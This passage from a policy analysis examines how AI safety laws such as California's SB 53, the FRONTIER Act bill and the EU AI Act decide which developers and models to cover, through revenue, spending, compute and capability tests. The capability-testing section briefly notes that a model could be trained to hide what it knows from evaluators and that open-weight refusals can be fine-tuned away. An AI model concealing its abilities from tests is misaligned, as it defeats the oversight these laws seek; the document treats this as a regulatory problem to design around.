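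The FRONTIER Act came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a draft of that proposal included a revenue threshold for "frontier developers". If that threshold applied to the lowest tier, a laboratory with no sales would have had no duties under the draft. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue test for that tier.

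The effect of a revenue test also depends on when the law measures revenue. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales jump in February does not count as a large developer until the following January. The FRONTIER Act measures revenue over the preceding 36 months, at the start of each month. After the act's first year, a newly large developer has 90 days to publish its safety framework.

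The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill from July 2026, would require certain companies to be able to shut down their models. Zvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill covers models based on their past revenue, so every new model would start outside the law. He considers a model's first day the most dangerous.

Foreign developers of open-weight models are harder to cover. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. One reason is that most of them give their best models away. Releasing a model's weights makes the model impossible to recall and also tends to keep its developer's revenue low. A few of the six may still exceed $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together very probably earn more than $30 billion in 2026, and a tenth of that split evenly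 among the six would put each above $500 million, though the real split is surely uneven.

Whether DeepSeek would exceed a revenue threshold is unclear because its founder also controls High-Flyer, a large hedge fund. Under an affiliate rule like California's, the fund's income would count towards DeepSeek's total, so a test meant to measure the size of an AI business could depend on the fund's investment returns that year.

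Spending would be a better test than revenue for companies like Z.ai. Its prospectus reported about 2.2 billion yuan ($305 million) in research and development spending in 2024, seven times its revenue. Three years at that rate would total about $915 million, and its spending was growing quickly, so Z.ai has probably passed both the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test and its $50 million revenue test by now. The bill would still exclude GLM-5, because the financial tests apply only to developers with a model above 10^26 operations.

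It is also easier to write a law that covers a foreign company than to make the company comply. Morrison Foerster observes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to Californian developers, while New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. But a fine has little effect on a company with few American assets, and it does not remove published weights from the internet.

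Small firms that use distillation would escape every financial test on this scale. The student model in the earlier example cost about $5 million to train, 1/200 of Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. Falling costs weaken spending tests as well as compute thresholds, because a later developer who needs less compute to match a model usually needs less money too.

The next table shows how different financial tests would apply to developers of models below 10^26, assuming that OpenAI has also trained a larger model and the other developers have not.

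| Rule | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Well-funded laboratory with no sales | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Small firm using distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act as written | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 after the July 2025 amendment | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Revenue above $500 million, with no compute test | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
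| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered if it spends enough | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act's "large" financial tests, with no compute test | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for that case. If only a few firms were involved, a second set of company rules might work. If there were many, they consider strict controls on who may possess powerful models, but they worry about personal liberty and doubt the controls would work without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

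### Singling out a few large speakers

A revenue test is content-neutral because it doesn't depend on a model's output. But the Supreme Court is also suspicious of laws that burden only a few speakers, because a government could use them to punish its critics. This concern matters even if AI models are not speech, since SB 53 requires the companies it covers to publish documents.

*Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) concerned a state tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The first $100,000 of paper and ink each year was exempt, so in 1974 only 11 publishers owed anything, and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid about two thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck down the tax. It found no evidence that Minnesota wanted to censor anyone, but objected to a special tax on the press and to an exemption that put the burden on a few large newspapers.

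Arkansas taxed general-interest magazines but exempted newspapers and religious, professional, trade and sports journals. The Court struck down this tax too, in *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987). Officials had to examine a magazine's content to decide whether it owed the tax, which made the case easier to decide than one about size alone.

The Court was more lenient in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), about a federal law that made cable companies carry local television stations. It said the government may treat one kind of speaker differently because of some special characteristic, which here was that a cable company controlled most of the channels reaching its customers' homes and could cut off a rival station. The Court also stressed that the law applied to almost all cable systems, unlike the taxes on a few publications. It applied intermediate scrutiny, and three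 years later it upheld the law.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows that even a law naming one company can survive a First Amendment challenge. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban in the United States. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but found that China's potential access to data on 170 million American users justified special treatment. It upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny and warned that a law aimed at another speaker would need its own analysis.

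Lower courts have disagreed about size thresholds for social media. A 2021 Florida law covered platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly users. A federal judge blocked it, partly because it treated otherwise identical platforms differently based on size and exempted companies that owned theme parks. The Eleventh Circuit kept most of the law blocked, but it refused to apply strict scrutiny to the whole statute and thought most of its disclosure rules were probably valid.

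Texas's law covered platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users. The Fifth Circuit accepted that threshold because the largest platforms had unusual market power. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court set aside both appeals court decisions for other reasons, so neither is binding.

California's climate disclosure laws are a closer comparison with SB 53 because they also use revenue thresholds, of $1 billion for emissions reports and $500 million for financial-risk reports. The Ninth Circuit has blocked the financial-risk reports but let the emissions reports go ahead, which suggests that a revenue threshold does not by itself invalidate a disclosure law. But the climate laws apply to thousands of companies in many industries, while the full duties of SB 53 may apply to fewer than ten.

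That small number makes SB 53 look like Minnesota's tax, and the act's revenue test works much like the tax's exemption for the first $100,000 of paper and ink. But California has a better justification. The act first selects developers that have trained very large models, which is connected to the danger. It then spares companies that are less able to pay for the work, which also reduces the burden on speech. The committee analyses show concern for startups and concessions to opponents, but no sign of hostility to any company's views. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny and accept the two tests together.

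Using revenue alone would weaken that defence. The law would apply to more companies, which helps under *Turner*, but high revenue is not evidence that a company's models are dangerous. Research spending is more closely connected to the risk. A challenger could still argue that computation and research are to an AI developer what paper and ink are to a newspaper, and that the state has again singled out those who use the most. The state could answer that it uses spending only to decide who must report and does not tax it. No court appears to have ruled on such a test for AI developers.

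## Would an adjustable cutoff or a capability test close the gap?

Financial tests don't reach small developers, who build many of the models that the laws miss. A legislature could instead adjust the compute threshold as methods improve, or cover models based on their capabilities. Either approach would bring in some of the missed models. The most promising design combines them. Developers would have to test every model above a low compute threshold, and heavier duties would apply only to models with worrying results. But the smallest capable models would still fall below the threshold, and the design would need regular updating.

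### Who may change the number

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Secretary to define which models companies had to report and to update that definition regularly. The American threshold of 10^26 operations was a placeholder until the Secretary issued the first definition. The department had not replaced the figure when President Trump rescinded the order, and legislators had already copied it.

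SB 1047 would have let officials update its compute thresholds. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a new state division would have set the main threshold and the one for fine-tuning every year from 2027. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a later text, gave the job to the Government Operations Agency. But only the Legislature could have changed the bill's minimum training cost of $100 million, and that minimum would have made a lower compute threshold almost useless. At $140 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25, so cutting the threshold to 10^25 would have added no models trained with less than 7 × 10^25. If chips became twice as cost-effective, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26, and the 10^26 threshold would no longer affect which models the bill covered.

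An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists removing this power among the concessions made to opponents in September 2025. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the Legislature recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The compute threshold changes only if the Legislature passes a bill.

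For this review, the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the California Department of Technology to consider how to keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers determine before training whether the law will cover them. It must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes.

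These instructions favour compute over capability tests because nobody can run a capability test before training. They also make it easier to recommend a higher threshold than a lower one, because an efficient model six months behind the leaders is not at the frontier. Orrick treats the review as a safeguard against "scope creep", in which cheaper computing brings more developers under the law. The department's instructions do not include the Legislature's finding about dangerous models behind the frontier.

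No recommendation from this review seems to be public yet. The department accepted comments until 1 June 2026, and in early August the entry for the review in a public register of agency reports listed none as filed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) describes which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

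On 18 November, California's governor published separate proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calling for independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI systems that design their successors. Neither this announcement nor the longer list in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* includes a new compute figure. But Newsom also wants the state to set baseline standards for "all AI companies". If legislators took that literally, the standards would also apply to developers below the 10^26 threshold. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign any bill.

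Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. They have three months to object and can extend that to six. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission does not appear to have used this power.

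The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a similar power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but only to raise the thresholds. The Under Secretary would have to choose the level that best separates models presenting catastrophic risk from those that don't, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the threshold, which the Under Secretary could not do. As in SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations could not count as presenting a catastrophic risk under the law.

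| Law or bill | Who may change the compute threshold | Direction | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The Legislature, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | Either | An ordinary bill |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, every year from 2027 | Either, but the $100 million minimum stays | Approval by a new Board of Frontier Models |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Either | Objection by the Parliament or member states |
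| FRONTIER Act bill | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Public comment; at least 180 days before a change takes effect |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | Congress, on a proposal from the Energy Secretary | Either | Joint resolution |

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the procedure in the last row. Congress passes a joint resolution the same way it passes a law, so the Energy Secretary could only make suggestions.

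### How much can a legislature delegate?

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests pairing a broad definition in the statute with a more detailed one that an agency can update. American courts would probably let an agency update a compute threshold in this way. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court applies this test leniently. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it let a federal agency decide how much telephone companies must pay into a fund for rural and low-income service. An instruction to set the threshold where catastrophic risk begins seems at least as clear as the instructions in that case.

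An agency is more likely to lose in court because it has exceeded its authority under the statute. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. A regulator who cut the threshold a hundredfold, and so covered hundreds of small companies, could face that objection unless the statute plainly allowed such a large cut.

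California's courts require the Legislature to settle the basic policy itself, but they let it tie a number to an outside measure. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's Supreme Court approved a proposed ordinance that linked firefighters' pay in Alhambra to pay in Los Angeles. A threshold that followed a published measure of algorithmic efficiency would work similarly. In Europe, delegated acts may change only the non-essential parts of a law. The AI Act expressly lets the Commission change the compute threshold this way, but the Commission would have a weaker case for using a delegated act to replace compute with another kind of trigger.

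### Lower or higher?

*What Are Frontier AI Models*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, argues that the important question is how to cover the most worrying capabilities without hampering development. No compute threshold does both well. The next table applies three thresholds to models already discussed, using the same rough compute estimates and the 2025 price of $140 million for 10^26 operations.

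| Threshold | Cost of a run that size | Newly covered | An older, weaker model it also covers | A capable model it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $140 million | Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 | – | GPT-5 |
| 10^25 | $14 million | GPT-5, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3-Max | GPT-4 (2023) | Kimi K2.5 |
| 3 × 10^24 | $4.2 million | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | Qwen3-30B-A3B |

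A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would cover most of the missed models with compute estimates. It would also cover models that give little cause for concern. For example, it would cover Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B but not the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored higher on most tests. Any compute threshold leads to such errors across models from different years, because compute doesn't reflect improvements in method.

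Lowering the threshold also increases the regulator's workload. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, cutting it from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028. There seems to be no comparable forecast for 3 × 10^24. A threshold that low would cover companies with a few million dollars to spend on computing. SB 53's full duties would be a heavy burden for them, though a single round of tests might not be.

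Raising the threshold in step with the largest training runs would keep the number of covered models small. If it stayed at a tenth of the largest run, about 15 new models a year would cross it. However, developers' largest runs have been growing four- or fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given ability falls at least threefold. The ratio between the threshold and the compute needed for a dangerous ability would therefore grow by a factor of 12 to 15 every year. Such a threshold suits a law about the newest dangers, because it covers the developers most likely to meet them first, but it would not address an older danger that now requires little compute.

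### A threshold that falls automatically

A statute could instead lower its threshold each year by a measured rate of efficiency gain, much as some laws adjust payments for inflation. If the threshold starts at T₀ and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

T = T₀ / g^t

This keeps the effective compute at the threshold constant. Developers would still know before training whether a model would cross the threshold, as long as the regulator published the cutoff in advance and applied the one in force when a run began. The rule would also stay content-neutral, because officials would measure industry-wide progress rather than grade the answers of the model they were classifying.

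The wide range of estimates for g makes this difficult. The table starts at 10^26 in October 2023 and uses three of the rates given earlier: efficiency in pre-training, the broader central estimate, and median catch-up progress.

| Yearly rate (g) | October 2024 | October 2026 | Cost of a run that size, at 2025 prices | October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5.2 million | 4.1 × 10^23 |
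| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $650,000 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | $34,000 | 9.5 × 10^19 |

If the threshold fell at the slowest rate, it would now be close to the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which is a sensible level. At the fastest rate, it would already cover Bloomberg's 2023 financial model, and by 2028 it would cover a training run that costs about $130. A statute with an automatic formula could produce that unintended result if officials overestimated progress for a few years in a row.

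The formula also keeps one level of ability covered by the law permanently, whether or not it turns out to be dangerous. Nobody knew in October 2023 what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do, because no developer was known to have trained one. If models with that level of ability prove harmless, the threshold should stop falling. A sensible version would therefore let the regulator suspend the yearly reduction if it published its reasons, and would set a minimum below which the threshold could not fall without new legislation.

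A short-lived export rule moved its cutoff in the opposite direction. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best published model. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply.

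The exemption made sense for export control, because there is little point in keeping a closed model from a foreign buyer who can download a better one. In a safety law, it would exempt models just as their abilities became widely available. If officials judged power by Epoch AI's capability index, the publication of Kimi K2.5, which scores 148, would have exempted Grok 4, which scores 147, without making either model safer.

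A safety law could use the same reference point without the exemption, and cover every model at least as capable as the best open-weight model. A new open-weight leader would be covered on the day it appeared. But the standard would rise with each new leader, so a later copy of last year's dangerous model would not be covered. Officials would also have to measure capability, which would remove most of the simplicity of a compute threshold.

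### When operations stop being comparable

Epoch AI considers simple updates to the threshold "likely insufficient" because distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training each add a different and poorly understood amount of ability per operation. It accepts that regular updates could account for better pre-training methods if those were the only change.

Epoch guesses that o1 took less than 10 per cent more compute to train than GPT-4o, yet o1 did far better on science and mathematics questions. If the guess is right, separating the two with a threshold would require measuring compute to within 10 per cent, but the European Commission accepts estimates that are off by as much as 30 per cent.

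Changing which operations count would help only a little. Epoch gives the example of Microsoft's phi-4, where a stronger model wrote much of the training text. Counting the computation used to write that text would add only about 25 per cent to phi-4's pre-training total. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Even a perfect count of the operations used to build these environments would not show how much K2 learned from them.

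This is a strong objection to using compute to measure ability. It is a weaker objection to using compute to choose which models deserve a closer look, which Epoch still thinks compute can do. Flagging many harmless models is acceptable if the next step takes little effort, but missing many dangerous ones is not, so setting the threshold lower matters more than setting it precisely.

### Covering a model because of what it can do

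The EU AI Act already has a capability test as well as a compute threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can give a model this designation even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

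Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data and compute, its results on benchmarks, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and the kinds of input and output it handles, such as biological sequences. Another criterion is the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

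The Commission could use these criteria against a model like Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched Grok 4 with far less compute. It does not appear to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP. Part of the reason is that the capability standard compares a model with the most advanced current ones. A model six months behind them could help with a serious cyberattack and still fail to meet that standard. The Commission might then rely on the model's impact, but business users who download weights don't have to register with the developer, so it may not know how many businesses use the model.

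Designation also takes time and usually starts after release. The delay is acceptable for a closed model because its provider can still change or withdraw it. For an open-weight model, the Commission could require tests and reports from the developer but could not get the weights back. A provider must wait six months after the decision before asking for the designation to end.

California considered a capability test too. Early drafts of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models expected to perform similarly. In one version, a model qualified if its developer used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. By June 2024, the minimum training cost had replaced this clause.

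The clause fixed the level of ability at a particular date, so better algorithms would have brought more models under the law. No developer is known to have finished a 10^26 model in 2024, so the nearest substitute is Grok 3, from February 2025, which scores 139 on Epoch's index. With that score as the cutoff, the clause would have covered GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and o4-mini, all probably trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

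However, a developer in 2024 would have struggled to apply it because there was no finished model to compare with and the draft did not specify which benchmarks to use. The wording also tied expected performance to the amount of compute, so the developer of a distilled model could have argued that its performance came from the teacher model instead.

The same drafts included a "limited duty exemption", which would have let the developer of a model above the threshold avoid most duties by showing that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. The Assembly committee removed this as well. An exemption of this kind can't bring dangerous small models under the law, because it only reduces duties for models already above the threshold.

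### Which capabilities should a law test?

The tests a law could use differ in what they detect, how easily a developer could avoid them, and how well they would withstand a First Amendment challenge.

| Kind of test | Example | Missed models it would find | Easiest way to avoid it | Risk of a content-based challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark | Graduate-level science questions | Most strong general models, dangerous or not | Leave out results, or wait for the benchmark to go out of date | Moderate |
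| Dangerous function | Breaking into a practice computer network | Models that can hack or act without supervision | Give the model too little time or too few tools | Lowest |
| Dangerous information | Correcting a failed experiment with a virus | Models that could help with weapons | Train the model to refuse or to hide what it knows | Highest |

Developers have little reason to deliberately score low on general benchmarks, because low scores put off customers. But a general score is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is, and any cutoff would be arbitrary. For example, a law covering models that score at least 145 on Epoch's index would include Kimi K2.5 but exclude gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141. Qwen3-Max, at exactly 145, could move in or out of coverage whenever Epoch revised the index. Because private organisations can change their tests whenever they like, a statute would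 have to specify a fixed version or have a public body maintain a test.

Tests of dangerous functions measure something closer to the harm than training compute. A model either gets into a practice network or it doesn't, and a program can record the result. As in *Corley*, a state could argue that it is regulating what software does. But the result depends on how hard the testers try. In Lyptus's experiment, a higher token limit raised the length of hacking task that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle from 3.1 hours of human work to 10.5. If a law applied to models that could handle eight-hour tasks, the testers' token budget would determine whether this model was covered. The law would need to fix the budget and tools, and expand both as computation got cheaper.

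Testing whether a model provides dangerous information is the best way to find models that could help an amateur make a weapon. Such tests are also the easiest to challenge in court, because an official has to grade answers on a forbidden subject. Developers can lower a model's score by training it to refuse, but if the model is open-weight, somebody may later fine-tune the refusals away. Testers should therefore remove the safeguards first. The questions also have to stay secret, because developers could train on published ones and some would be dangerous to publish.

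American laws already use some capability tests, but only for models above the compute threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and check each frontier model against them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as basing obligations on what a system can do. But the bill first selects models by compute, then leaves much of the assessment to the developer.

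### Testing first, heavier duties later

A two-step law would lower the compute threshold but place lighter duties on developers of models just above it. Anyone who trained a foundation model with more than 3 × 10^24 operations would have to put it through a fixed set of tests before release and send the results to the state. The developer would need a published framework, risk assessments and audits only if the model exceeded a danger level in those tests. Developers of models above 10^26 operations could keep their present duties whatever the results.

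The cost would depend on the tests. If a full set cost $200,000, it would add about 5 per cent to the computing cost of a training run of 3 × 10^24 operations, but only 0.14 per cent at 10^26. A small company could probably afford that once or twice a year, but it could not afford to repeat the whole set for every minor update. The law would therefore need a rule on modifications. Without one, thousands of versions of large Llama models might each need testing. The European one-third rule would exempt almost all of them, but it would also exempt the kind of reasoning training that produced R1.

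Lowering the threshold would also delay the point at which developers could produce a dangerous ability without being covered by the law. If the ability first appears at 10^27 operations, the compute needed for it has to fall tenfold before another developer can escape the present American laws, but about 333-fold to escape a threshold of 3 × 10^24. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the lower threshold adds ln 33.3 / ln g years. That is 3.2 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, two years at sixfold, 15 months at 16-fold and ten months at 60-fold. On the faster estimates, legislators would have to lower the threshold again within a couple of years of passing the law.

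California has started to build a system for running capability tests. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Testers are less independent if developers choose and pay them. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing organisation METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. Newsom's expert group suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Governments can also test open-weight models themselves, as British and American officials did with Kimi K3.

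The tests will need updating as often as the threshold. The FRONTIER Act bill has a useful rule for this, though it covers only the largest developers. An outside verifier would have to explain in its licence application how its benchmarks and methods will keep up with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if those benchmarks or methods became obsolete. A two-step law could impose the same condition on whoever tests the smaller models.

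The first step would probably be as safe under the First Amendment as the present threshold, since it still depends on an arithmetic total. The reporting duty might be safer than SB 53's risk summaries, because a score on a prescribed test is a fact about a product. It is closer to the emissions figures that the Ninth Circuit allowed than to the predictions it blocked. A company could object to the state's choice of test, but it would not have to give an opinion about the chance of a catastrophe.

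The second step is more open to a First Amendment challenge when the trigger is a test of dangerous information. A legislature could reduce that risk by letting only functional tests trigger heavier duties, while requiring developers to report the results of dangerous-information tests in confidence. The state would then learn which models could help with a biological weapon but could not require more of their developers on that basis. Alternatively, the legislature could accept strict scrutiny for this one trigger and rely on *Humanitarian Law Project*, where the Supreme Court upheld a content-based rule on national security grounds. Preventing mass death is as compelling as any state interest, but the state would still have to show that no narrower rule would work.

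Models like Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained with about 8 × 10^23 operations, would remain outside even the lower threshold. So would specialised biology models, which need their own rule. A legislature could revive the separate threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for them and attach the same testing duty to it. For small general models, letting a regulator designate individual models, as the European Commission can, would be more practical than lowering the threshold again, because the regulator could act on evidence about one model without testing thousands of others.
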